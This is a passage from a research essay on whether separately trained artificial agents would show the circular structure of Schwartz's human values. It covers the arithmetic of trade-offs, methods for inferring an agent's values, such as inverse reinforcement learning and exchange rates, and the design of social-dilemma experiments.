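| British students | 119 | Three months | Universalism and benevolence changed places; stimulation lay near tradition and conformity |
| Australian adults | 135 | Two years | Hedonism changed places with achievement and power; the social part of universalism lay near security |

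The changes broadly followed the circle in every group, though never exactly. Two dimensions accounted for 33% to 36% of the variance in the changes. They would account for about 20% even if the ten values changed independently, and somewhat more in a small sample, so the order of the values is better evidence than the amount of variance. Bardi and colleagues centred the scores in three of the groups, but they point out that centring does not determine which values fall when another rises.

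Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries. Those whose priorities fitted the circle less well at the start later changed their priorities more. The average correlations between poor fit and later change ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 when the researchers measured fit against Schwartz's theoretical circle, and from 0.29 to 0.40 when they used the map of the child's own sample.

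One possible reason is that conflicting priorities are hard to live by, so children revise them. But careless answers would also produce both a poor fit and large apparent changes. So the study is better evidence that poor fit predicts change than that conflict causes it.

The stronger correlations for each sample's own map suggest that some departures from Schwartz's circle are real features of a group. But large departures were rare. Across ten values in 13 samples, Daniel and colleagues found only one case of a value lying among its opposites, which was self-direction among young Swiss children.

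### A target for agents

The circle across people is the best main target because it has by far the most evidence. The circle within a person and the pattern of change are useful additional targets, and researchers should report each result separately.

| Human finding | What to measure in agents | What would count as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Circle across people | How separately trained agents differ in the relative priority they give each goal | Both main oppositions appear, and the goals follow the human order apart from small exchanges between neighbours |
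| Circle within a person | How one agent ranks its goals across many free choices | For most agents, priority falls gradually from the top goal towards the opposite side |
| Change that follows the circle | How an agent's priorities shift with further training or a change in its world | Neighbouring goals mostly shift together and opposite goals shift apart, though one goal may stray |

The number of exchanges to allow depends on the number of goals. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, *n* goals can form (*n* − 1)!/2 different orders around a circle. Allowing one exchange between neighbours makes *n* + 1 of these acceptable, including the exact order. With ten goals, only 11 of 181,440 orders would pass, and a chance match would be very unlikely even if two exchanges were allowed. With seven goals, 8 of 360 orders would pass, or about 2%. With five goals, 6 of 12 would pass,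 so a random order would have an even chance of matching. A study with five goals would have to require the exact order, which would still appear by chance one time in 12.

Some human samples would fail these rules, including the Chinese one, in which the two forms of benevolence lay far apart. Researchers should therefore score many human samples the same way and compare the agents with the resulting range. Agents that deviate no more than a typical human sample would meet the target. Agents that resemble the two failed clusters would match a minority of human samples but would not show a circle.

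Opposite goals should have the lowest correlations, but these correlations need not be negative in the raw scores. A misfit below 0.06 should not be required either, since only four of the seven clusters for which Steinmetz and colleagues could calculate misfit met that standard. If the agents differ along only one axis, the result is a partial match, like the nine flattened European samples.

The population of agents also has to be large enough for a fair comparison. The median sample in the analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues had 251 people, so about 250 separately trained agents would be a reasonable minimum. With far fewer, a poor match could be due to chance, as it may have been in the sample of 91 older people in China.

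## What pattern competing goals produce on their own

Goals can compete without forming a circle. If they only share a limited budget, every pair conflicts equally, so no goal is closer to some goals than to others. If agents differ along a single trade-off, the goals form a line. A circle requires two separate trade-offs and goals that combine them in different proportions. Simple arithmetic produces all three patterns, so researchers can use them as a baseline for judging the behaviour of trained agents.

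### One shared budget

Suppose every agent has 100 hours to divide among *n* goals. Agents divide the time differently, but the goals are interchangeable, so each has the same variance σ² and each pair has the same covariance *c*. The hours always add up to 100, so their total has a variance of zero. The variance of a total equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice:

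nσ² + n(n − 1)c = 0

The correlation between any two goals is therefore

r = c/σ² = −1/(n − 1)

When an agent divides a fixed number of hours between two goals, the correlation between the hours spent on each is −1, because every extra hour for one comes out of the other. With ten goals, the correlation between two of them is only −0.11, because an extra hour for one can come from any of the other nine.

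A flat map can't show this pattern accurately. The ten shares vary in only nine independent directions, because any nine of them determine the tenth. Each direction accounts for one ninth of the variance, so a flat map captures at most 2/9 of it, or about 22%. The ten goals are all equally far apart, and ten points on a page can't be. A mapping program therefore has to distort the distances, and which goals look like neighbours depends on chance differences in the sample.

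Centring can produce the same correlations even without competition. Subtracting each agent's average makes its scores add up to zero, just as a budget makes hours add up to 100. If ten goals vary independently and equally, each pair will correlate at −0.11 after centring, so a weak negative correlation between centred scores is not a sign of conflict.

A fixed total also limits how much conflict there can be. If ten goals have equal variances and a constant total, their correlations must average −0.11, whatever pattern they form. If some pairs conflict more strongly than that, others must conflict less or not at all. But no goals have to rise together, because the ten goals could form five pairs that each correlate at −1, with no correlation between goals from different pairs. Scarcity alone therefore cannot explain why some values are neighbours.

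Three goals are too few for a test. If their variances are equal and their total is constant, each pair correlates at −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, so the goals will lie evenly spaced around a circle no matter how the agents behave.

### Budgets of different sizes

Real agents rarely have identical budgets, and differences in skill or resources can hide a trade-off. Biologists have studied this problem because animals with many young often live as long as those with few. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* describes a standard explanation, the Y model of van Noordwijk and de Jong, in which an organism acquires resources and then splits them between two traits. The traits correlate negatively only if organisms differ more in how they split resources than in how much they acquire.

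Two goals that compete for the same hours can correlate positively or negatively across agents. For example, suppose agents have an average of 100 hours to split between two goals, and on average they give half to each. If the budget and the split vary independently, with standard deviations of 20 hours and 5 percentage points, the hours spent on the two goals correlate at 0.59. With standard deviations of 5 hours and 10 percentage points, they correlate at −0.88.

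Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, found this kind of reversal in birds. They combined 58 results from experiments that changed the number of chicks in a nest with 20 from studies of natural variation. Parents given extra chicks survived less well, but parents that naturally laid more eggs survived better. They attribute the second result to differences in quality between individuals. They also conclude that extra chicks reduce parents' survival only slightly within the range that birds naturally raise, so the hidden trade-off may not matter much in the wild. Researchers can run the equivalent experiment in a simulation by raising the reward for one goal and measuring the effect on the others.

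Agents may also divide a budget in stages. In *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*, Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003) describe a model in which organisms such as plants first divide resources between growth and reproduction, then divide the reproductive share between female and male functions. If plants differ much more in the first division than in the second, those that invest more in female function also tend to invest more in male function, even though the two compete. In the simulations, breeding from the plants with the highest value of one trait often revealed the trade-off, but they warn that this method can fail.

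An artificial agent might divide its time between itself and others, then divide the time for itself between food and safety. Food and safety could then look like neighbours even if no action served both. But dividing a budget in stages produces a tree, with related goals on the same branch. If the goals on each branch are interchangeable, the tree doesn't determine which goals on different branches should be neighbours, so it doesn't give the goals a circular order.

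### One trade-off

Now suppose that agents differ in only one systematic way, such as how much risk they take. Let *t* be an agent's position on this trade-off, and let each goal's score be *aᵢt* plus some variation of its own. If *t* and the scores all have a variance of 1, the correlation between goals *i* and *j* is

rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ

Two goals with weights of 0.9 and −0.9 correlate at −0.81, while a goal with a weight of zero correlates with no other goal. The goals so weighted lie along a line, with opposed goals at the ends and neutral ones in the middle. A circle has no neutral position, because every point on it has an opposite.

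The nine flattened European samples come close to this pattern, as do the two clusters of human studies that clearly failed to form a circle. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that the values in those clusters may reflect a single contrast between modernism and traditionalism. A population of agents could easily give the same result if, for instance, caution were the only lasting difference between them.

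### Two independent trade-offs

A circle appears when agents differ along two unrelated trade-offs and each goal depends on some mixture of the two. Let *u* and *v* be an agent's positions on the trade-offs, each with a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with the other. Give goal *i* an angle θᵢ and let its score be

xᵢ = u cos θᵢ + v sin θᵢ

The correlation between two goals is then

rᵢⱼ = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

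A language model can produce this same cosine pattern by scoring each value on its similarity to the value in the prompt, but here the pattern comes from differences in what agents do.

In practice, some of each goal's variation will be unrelated to either trade-off. If the trade-offs account for a share *s* of each goal's variance, every correlation shrinks to *s* times the cosine. The table below compares ten interchangeable goals sharing one budget to ten goals spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle.

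| Steps apart on the circle | Shared budget only | Two trade-offs, no other variation | Two trade-offs accounting for 60% of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.49 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.11 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Variance held by the best flat map | 22% | 100% | 68% |

The 68% is the 60% that the goals share plus two tenths of the remaining 40%, because the unrelated variation spreads evenly over ten dimensions.

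Goals that don't form a circle can also produce a high figure here. Suppose agents differed along three independent trade-offs of equal strength, with the goals spread evenly over a sphere. The best flat map would hold 67% of the variance, almost the same as for the noisy circle. The third dimension distinguishes the two cases because it holds 33% of the variance for the sphere but only 4% for the noisy circle.

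The two trade-offs also have to be roughly independent. If *u* and *v* correlate at 0.8, one dimension accounts for 90% of the variance among evenly spaced goals, and the circle flattens almost into a line. This may have happened in the two failed human clusters, where Schwartz's two axes had effectively merged into one.

Finally, some goals must depend on both trade-offs. If every goal depended on only one, the goals would form four clumps at right angles, with no order inside each clump. Hedonism helps fill the gap between openness and self-enhancement in the human circle because it belongs partly to each.

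### What kind of world produces a circle

Whether these conditions hold depends on which actions serve which goals. In a simple world with a fixed set of situations and actions, an agent's long-run score on a goal is how often it takes each action in each situation, multiplied by what that action yields for the goal, and added up over all situations and actions. Luo and Pappas use this fact to work out which combinations of scores are possible in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

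Two goals will tend to rise together across agents if the same actions serve both, and to conflict if actions that help one harm the other. The goals can form a circle only if both kinds of pair exist and the whole pattern of help and harm reduces to two dimensions.

Consider a forager that makes two decisions each day: how far to travel from its nest, and how much of its food to share with a partner. Travelling far leads to new places, while staying close keeps it safe. Keeping food raises its own energy, and sharing raises its partner's. Other goals depend on both decisions:

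| Goal | Distance travelled | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new places | Far | No effect |
| Eating rare food from distant places | Far | Keep |
| Its own energy | No effect | Keep |
| Building a private store at the nest | Near | Keep |
| Safety from predators | Near | No effect |
| Building a shared store at the nest | Near | Share |
| Its partner's energy | No effect | Share |
| Bringing its partner rare food | Far | Share |

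If agents vary equally and independently in the two decisions, and both matter equally to the mixed goals, these eight goals form a perfect circle. Neighbouring goals are 45 degrees apart and correlate at 0.71. Changing one rule could flatten the circle towards a line. For example, if food spoiled on long journeys, agents that travelled far would have little to share, so travelling far and keeping food would go together.

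The example also shows that a designer can easily create a circle by accident, so it is important to vary the layout of the world.

### Shapes with one corner for each task

Biologists have a geometric theory of trade-offs that seems to predict corners instead of circles. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) explains and extends a 2012 result that organisms that must perform *k* tasks should fall within a shape with *k* corners. Two tasks give a line segment, three give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Each corner represents the body or behaviour that would be best for a single task.

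The argument assumes that performance on each task falls with distance from that task's specialist. An organism outside the shape is farther from every specialist than some point inside the shape, so it performs worse on every task than an organism at that point would, and natural selection should eliminate it. An organism's position inside the shape depends on how much each task matters where it lives.

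The theory also covers behaviour. *The Geometry of Locomotive Behavioral States in C. elegans* describes how the worm's ways of moving fill a triangle. The corners are three extreme movement patterns, which the worm appears to mix in any proportion.

*Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* explains that the shape normally has one dimension fewer than the number of tasks. Ten tasks therefore give a nine-dimensional shape with ten corners, which is not close to a circle of ten values. The shared budget also gives a nine-dimensional shape, and is the special case in which the tasks are interchangeable.

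A corner represents an extreme agent, while a point on the value circle represents a goal, so a triangle of agents can produce a circle of goals. Suppose agents divide their time among activities A, B and C, and researchers measure six goals. Three goals each depend on one activity, and the other three each depend equally on two (A and B, B and C, or C and A). If the activities are interchangeable, the goals form a circle in the order A, AB, B, BC, C, CA. Neighbours correlate at 0.5, goals two steps apart at −0.5, and opposites at −1.

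Three activities can produce this circle because the time spent on two of them determines the time left for the third, so agents vary in only two dimensions. In such a world, any number of goals would fit on a two-dimensional map if their scores were proportional to the time spent on each activity.

Ten specialists could also lie in a plane, but only if their traits were related in the right way. Different mixtures of priorities could then put an agent at the same position. Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParTIpy* that this already happens with four specialists in two dimensions. For example, an agent at the centre of a square could be an equal mixture of the specialists at either pair of opposite corners.

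Sheftel and colleagues show that the straight edges of these shapes usually become mildly curved if performance on different tasks depends on traits in different ways. In more extreme cases, the shape for three tasks can consist of several connected regions. Sheftel and colleagues also drew a curved triangle around data on the wings and mass of 108 bat species, but they fitted it by hand, so the match is only an illustration.

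Researchers also disagree about how well real organisms fit the theory. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"*, argues that the original tests wrongly treated data points as independent, which made the results look more significant than they were. Two papers in 2021 raised further objections, including that species may resemble one another because of shared ancestry. Adler, Tendler and colleagues, in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, reject these later objections as baseless. Artificial agents trained from copies of one partly trained network could raise the same problem, because they would share a kind of ancestry.

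The geometry is different again for agents that learn from several rewards. Luo and Pappas prove that, in a finite world that meets certain conditions, the possible combinations of long-run scores form a shape with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. There can be far more corners than goals, and the proof does not imply that the goals form a circle. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) reports a similar shape for agents that give less weight to later rewards.

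This geometry could also make a circle harder to find. When an agent maximises a weighted sum of its rewards, at least one corner is always among its best options. A small change in the weights may therefore leave its behaviour unchanged or move it abruptly to another corner. Even if researchers varied the weights smoothly, the trained agents' behaviour might fall into a few clusters.

### Two candidate trade-offs

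Many kinds of agent seem likely to face two trade-offs. The first is between exploring and playing safe, which resembles Schwartz's axis between openness to change and conservation. An agent that only repeats what has worked may never find something better, but trying new actions exposes it to losses. The second is between an agent's own reward and the rewards of others, which resembles his axis between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. An agent living among others can often gain reward by reducing theirs, or give up some of its own to help them.

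There is some reason to expect lasting differences on both. Govoni and colleagues describe the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that has an early bad experience with an option avoids it and so never learns that the option is usually good. Two agents with identical rewards could end up with different levels of caution through luck alone. Govoni and colleagues also list cooperation versus competition among the trade-offs researchers often use to describe individual differences.

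However, the resemblance is not yet evidence that agents share the human pattern, because someone who already knows Schwartz's axes can easily pick two trade-offs that match them. Govoni and colleagues also mention speed against accuracy, and trade-offs between immediate and delayed reward or between effort and rest are just as plausible. These five candidates give ten possible pairs, most of which would look much less like Schwartz's theory.

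The match with Schwartz's values is also loose. A solitary forager plays safe by avoiding losses, whereas Schwartz's conservation values include conformity and tradition, which involve other people's expectations. Exploration may be only a means to more reward, but people can value independence for its own sake. Exploration also often declines during training, so an apparent difference in openness could mean only that one agent has trained for longer.

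An agent's own reward and the rewards of others do not always conflict. In a social dilemma, the two may be positively correlated across the whole population if some groups cooperate and others do not.

Even if both trade-offs appear and are independent, the order of their four ends around the circle adds no evidence. Once exploring lies opposite playing safe, and one's own reward lies opposite the rewards of others, only one circular order is possible, apart from its mirror image. Goals that lie between the ends would be more informative. In people, for example, pleasure lies between openness and self-enhancement, while security lies between conformity and power. If comparable goals fell in the same positions in agents, and the designer had not built that order into the world, the resemblance would be much harder to dismiss.

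## Choosing what counts as a value in an agent without language

A foraging agent trained by reinforcement learning cannot rate how important safety is to it, so researchers have to infer its values from something else. They could use the weights on its reward channels, stable patterns in its behaviour, goals inferred from its choices, or patterns inside its network. Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same agent depending on which of these they use. For example, if a designer rewards the agent for avoiding predators, but all the predators in its training world live in forests, the agent may learn only to stay out of forests even though the reward was for safety.

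### What makes a goal value-like

An agent without language can meet the behavioural part of Schwartz's definition of values if its goals pass four tests.

A value-like goal should be stable over time. An agent that has finished training meets this requirement trivially, because its policy no longer changes. Researchers should therefore test agents that are still learning, or compare copies saved at different points late in training. The goal should also hold across situations, so a forager that avoids predators on one map should avoid them on maps it has never seen.

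The agent should keep pursuing the goal even when that means giving up a little of something else. An agent that visits new places only when there is no food nearby may just be wandering. If it still visits them when the detour means losing 5% of its food, novelty-seeking is a better explanation. Finally, the goal should conflict with at least one other, because a goal that never does has no place in a trade-off structure. Researchers shouldn't require it to conflict with any particular goal, since that would build the value circle into the selection.

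### Reward weights

When an agent has several reward channels, the designer usually gives each channel a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats such weights as an agent's value system. The weights are exact and easy to compare, but they are not findings, because the designer sets them. If a designer trains 250 foragers and chooses their weights on food and safety to correlate at −0.5, we learn nothing about foragers from that correlation.

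The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the reward, so a weight of 2 has no fixed meaning as a measure of importance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who weights travel time twice as heavily as fuel. A city route scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the highway. If the unit of time were half as long, the time scores would double and the same weights would give −9.2 and −9.6, so the driver would go through the city.

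An agent may also learn something other than what its reward was meant to teach. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

Even a correctly learned reward may leave out part of what an agent values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an agent's values also lie in how it divides up its options. Her example is a woman who has given up her religion but still plans meals by asking "meat or dairy?" instead of "spicy or not?". Similarly, if a forager's network does not distinguish familiar partners from strangers, no set of weights can make it favour the familiar ones.

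Reward weights are still useful for checking other measures. If a method cannot recover even large differences between the known weights of trained agents, researchers have little reason to trust it on agents whose goals they don't know.

### Stable behaviour

Researchers can instead record many features of behaviour and keep the consistent ones. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* is a good example of this screening, although it studied language models. It used 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models and first removed the average effects of the task and of the software running the model. It then applied three tests in turn to 318 candidate features. The last column of the table below shows how these tests could be adapted to foragers.

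| Test | Threshold | Features left | Equivalent for foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Reliability of 0.70 between two random halves of the runs on a task | 179 | Same agent and map, different random starts |
| Stable across tasks | Average correlation of 0.30 between tasks | 118 | Different maps, predators and partners |
| Separates models | At least 10% of the variance lies between models | 79 | Separately trained agents |

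The threshold of 0.30 may look low, but the study chose it because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it.

A feature can pass all three tests without being a value. Of the 79 features, 48 describe wording, such as how often a model writes "we", and the study did not test whether models would give anything up to keep these habits. The study also used another language model to label the models' actions, and its agreement with a human was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simulation avoids this labelling problem because its code can count meals, attacks and gifts exactly.

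The third test also has a drawback. If every forager avoids predators equally, the test will exclude safety, even though safety may be each agent's strongest goal. This is acceptable when researchers are studying differences between agents, but they should put such goals back when studying the priorities within one agent.

Stable behaviour can also reflect ability. A forager may stay near its nest because it is slow, not because it values safety. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses extreme versions of this problem, such as a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The paper also describes a possible remedy from earlier work, which is to measure what an agent can do and then how much of that ability it uses for a given goal. For the slow forager, this would mean measuring how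 far it travels when no predators are present.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards that would explain an agent's choices. In the version used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a program estimates the weights on several known rewards, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights until that behaviour matches the observed choices.

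In tests on simulated agents whose true weights were known, the method recovered the weights almost perfectly for a firefighting task with two values. It did less well on a map of Shanghai roads, where agents chose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For one agent, the true weights on these values were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights still produced the same routes, because roads that save fuel also tend to save time and the method could therefore move weight from efficiency to sustainability without affecting the agent's choices.

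This is a serious problem for a study of the value circle, because the same actions tend to serve neighbouring values. When the method overestimates one neighbour, it is likely to underestimate the other. Across many agents, these errors could make neighbours look like opposites.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Take any reward r(s, a) for action *a* in state *s*, give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), and define a new reward:

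r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and β is the discount on later rewards. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. This changes the total reward of every plan from that state by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. For example, one reward function might give a forager a bonus for entering its nest and a penalty for leaving, while another ignores the nest. With the bonus and penalty correctly adjusted for the discount, foragers with either function would behave identically.

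Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by changing the agent's environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the researcher can observe everything and design new environments, and if the agent always maximises its goal and generalises perfectly. A simulation can meet the first two conditions, but trained agents often fail the others, as the maze agent did. Researchers may not need to identify the goal exactly, though. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences across the training environments, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments even when the true rewards remain uncertain.

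An agent's choices also reveal little about how it ranks the options it rejects. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards inferred from observed behaviour may only separate the best behaviour from the rest. If a forager always eats berries, its choices don't show whether it prefers nuts to seeds. Researchers can find out by removing the berries and observing which of the two it eats.

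Researchers also have to decide how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result only reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. Their warning is fair, but a measurement can still be useful. Researchers can choose the description that best predicts behaviour in new situations, and check whether the ranking of goals changes under a broader or narrower one.

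### Exchange rates

Biologists can compare an animal's goals more directly by adjusting how much one option offers until the animal has no preference. Abrahams and Dill (1989), in *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, gave ten guppies a choice between two feeders, one with a risk of predation. They calculated how much extra food would make up for the danger. When they added it, similar numbers of fish used each feeder, although the extra food influenced males less than females. *How do Allenby's gerbils titrate risk and reward* (2020) found that when owls were present, open ground had to hold four times as much food as bushes to be equally attractive. When vipers made the bushes riskier, the ratio was between two and four.

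The same method works for artificial agents. Suppose a forager repeatedly chooses between a safe patch with 10 units of food and a risky patch where it has a 5% chance of being attacked. An attack costs it 100 units of stored food. Researchers vary the food in the risky patch and record how often two agents choose it:

| Food in the risky patch | Agent A chooses it | Agent B chooses it |
|---|---|---|
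| 10 | 6% | 34% |
| 12 | 12% | 50% |
| 15 | 27% | 73% |
| 18 | 50% | 88% |
| 21 | 73% | 95% |

Agent A is indifferent at 18 units, so it requires 8 extra units to accept the risk. But the risk of attack lowers average food intake by 5 units (5% of 100), so an agent that only maximized its average intake would be indifferent at 15. Only the remaining 3 units can reflect a separate weight on safety. Agent B is indifferent at 12, which is 3 units below the break-even point. It may underestimate the danger, or something else about the risky patch may attract it.

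Changing the risk helps to explain why the agent requires 3 extra units. If the chance of attack rises to 10%, the break-even point rises to 20. An agent that is avoiding the danger should now require 6 extra units and be indifferent at 26. An agent that dislikes the patch for another reason, perhaps its colour, should still require 3 and be indifferent at 23.

Exchange rates can change with an agent's condition. At the middle of three diet levels in the guppy experiment, risk had its greatest effect on females and its smallest effect on males. Researchers should therefore compare foragers with the same energy reserves, then repeat the test with higher or lower reserves. They should also vary the amount of food on offer during training, because an agent may react erratically to an amount it has never encountered.

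Ten goals make 45 pairs. If one of the goals is food, researchers can measure the value of the other nine in units of food, then use the remaining 36 pairs to check for consistency. For example, if a new place is worth 6 units of food and a given reduction in risk is worth 3, the agent should be willing to give up the new place for twice that reduction. If it isn't, a single list of weights cannot describe its priorities.

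Measuring each goal's exchange rate as the amount of food an agent will give up for it creates a problem when comparing agents. An agent that gives little weight to food will give up a lot of it for everything else, so all the exchange rates will tend to rise together across agents. To correct for this, researchers can set the amount of each goal so that its average exchange rate across agents is one unit of food, then divide each agent's rates by that agent's own average. Like centring, this pushes the correlations slightly below zero, which the analysis must allow for.

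Researchers who use exchange rates also have to assume that the agent sees the same options they do. Aronowitz notes that economists who infer preferences from choices have to take a set of options for granted. If a forager can't recognise the signs of a predator, researchers can't infer how it weighs safety from its willingness to enter the risky patch.

### Patterns inside the network

Researchers can also look for goals in the numbers inside an agent's network. Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the maze agent's network. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. They found 11 by eye that followed the cheese's position.

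They then replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in this part of the network could also send the agent towards a chosen spot, though not reliably.

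Experiments like this show that a pattern affects behaviour, which observation alone cannot show. But a channel that follows the cheese shows only where the agent registers the cheese, not how much weight it gives to reaching it. A forager, for example, must track predators as well as food, and only its behaviour shows which it approaches. The 11 channels were also only part of the mechanism, because moving the real cheese influenced the agent more than editing the channels did.

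The same agent shows why a single number may not describe a goal. It was more likely to pursue cheese that was close, and an average over all mazes would hide this dependence on the situation. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

Exchange rates are the best main measure for a test of the value circle, because they put different goals in the same unit and measuring them means making the agent give something up. Screening can identify which goals are worth measuring this way, and inverse reinforcement learning can check whether the exchange rates predict behaviour in a richer world. Internal patterns are most useful for explaining unexpected results, such as agent B's attraction to the risky patch.

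### From human values to behaviour

To compare agents with people, researchers have to decide which behaviour corresponds to which human value. The table below lists one possible test for each of Schwartz's ten values. In each test, the agent should have to give up food to perform the behaviour.

| Human value | Behaviour in an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Controlling resources and restricting others' moves | Control may only be a way to get food |
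| Achievement | Outperforming others on a task with a visible score | Agents may share no standard of success |
| Hedonism | Seeking a rewarding taste that provides no energy | All reward resembles pleasure in some way |
| Stimulation | Seeking new places and objects | Novelty may lead to food |
| Self-direction | Choosing for itself when a default is equally good | Hard to separate from stimulation |
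| Universalism | Helping strangers | The agent may mistake strangers for partners |
| Benevolence | Helping familiar partners | The partner may return the favour |
| Tradition | Keeping an inherited group practice that no longer pays | Slow learning looks the same |
| Conformity | Following a group rule when nobody can punish a breach | The agent may not notice that it is safe from punishment |
| Security | Accepting a lower average return to avoid variance | Leaves out the stability of society |

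Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Researchers can separate benevolence from trade by testing whether an agent helps a partner it will never meet again. They can separate stimulation from foraging by training agents in a world where new places never contain extra food. Security needs at least two tests, since an agent might give something up for a steady food supply but ignore predators.

More generally, values can look closely related just because their tests are similar. Benevolence and universalism both involve giving something up to help others, so an agent that is good at delivering food may score high on both. Questionnaire items with similar wording can cause the same problem. Researchers should measure each value with at least two unrelated tasks, such as giving food and warning of predators, and check whether benevolence measured by one task still lies close to universalism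 measured by the other. People who don't know the predicted circle of values should also match the behaviours to the values.

Tradition is the hardest value to translate, because it needs a group with a history. A simulation could replace old agents with new ones that learn a route to food by following their elders. Researchers could then open a better route and measure how much food the newcomers give up before they switch. But an agent that learns slowly would also keep to the old route, and one whose training has ended might never leave it.

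A better test would compare an inherited route with one that the same agent discovered alone. Suppose the agent abandons its own route when an alternative offers 5% more food, but keeps the group's route until an alternative offers 20% more. Slow learning should affect both routes, so the difference is some evidence of attachment to the group's practice. But the agent might have learned only that its elders' routes usually lead to more food, in which case it could be following them to find food and not out of respect for custom.

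It would be sensible to leave tradition out of the main test and to report results that include it separately. Tradition shares a wedge of the circle with conformity, so omitting it leaves no large gap. The other nine values can form 20,160 circular orders, and only ten of these would pass if researchers allowed one swap between neighbours.

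## Testing populations of agents in social dilemmas

The evidence for the human circle comes mostly from differences between people, so the closest test on artificial agents compares many agents that live among others. Social dilemmas suit this test because each agent has to choose between its own reward and the group's. A complete study would have five steps:

1. Choose several dilemmas that bring different goals into conflict, and let every agent learn in all of them.
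2. Train many agents, each with its own network and its own random starting weights.
3. Freeze copies of the agents at several points late in training, so that the copies no longer learn.
4. Put every copy through the same set of probes, which are short, controlled situations such as a choice between two partners, or between food and an unexplored room.
5. Correlate the scores across agents to find out which behaviours go together.

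Researchers have carried out most of these steps, but not together. They have usually trained different agents for each dilemma and measured only a few behaviours. Testing whether two behaviours are correlated requires measuring both in the same agents, so these experiments can't show whether an agent that shares food in one world would also obey a rule in another.

### Separate networks and separate results

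Researchers commonly have all agents share one network. Govoni and colleagues explain that this makes learning more stable, because separate learners each face an environment that keeps changing as the others learn. But agents with the same network would all get about the same score on a probe, leaving no differences to correlate. They might still behave differently in ordinary play because they start in different places, such as one near a river and another near an orchard.

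Averaging over training runs loses the same information. Suppose four agents score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on generosity, and each gets the same score on caution. Another four have the same generosity scores but score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on caution. Both groups average 2.5 on each measure, but the correlation between generosity and caution is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. Reporting only the best agent also loses this information, because a correlation across agents can't be calculated from one agent.

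Researchers should average repeated trials of the same agent. Suppose agents choose a familiar partner about half the time, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 50 trials per agent, chance adds a standard deviation of about 7 points, so only two thirds of the variance in measured rates reflects real differences between agents. If a second behaviour is measured with equal noise, a true correlation of −0.6 between the two will appear as −0.4. With 200 trials per agent, it will appear as −0.53.

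Agents that train together are not independent, because each learns from what the others do. If *N* agents come from populations of *m*, and members of the same population correlate at *ρ* on some behaviour, the effective number of independent agents is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With *ρ* at 0.5, 250 agents in 50 populations of five are equivalent to only about 83 independent agents. Researchers who need 250 independent agents should therefore train about 250 populations, and can then probe every member.

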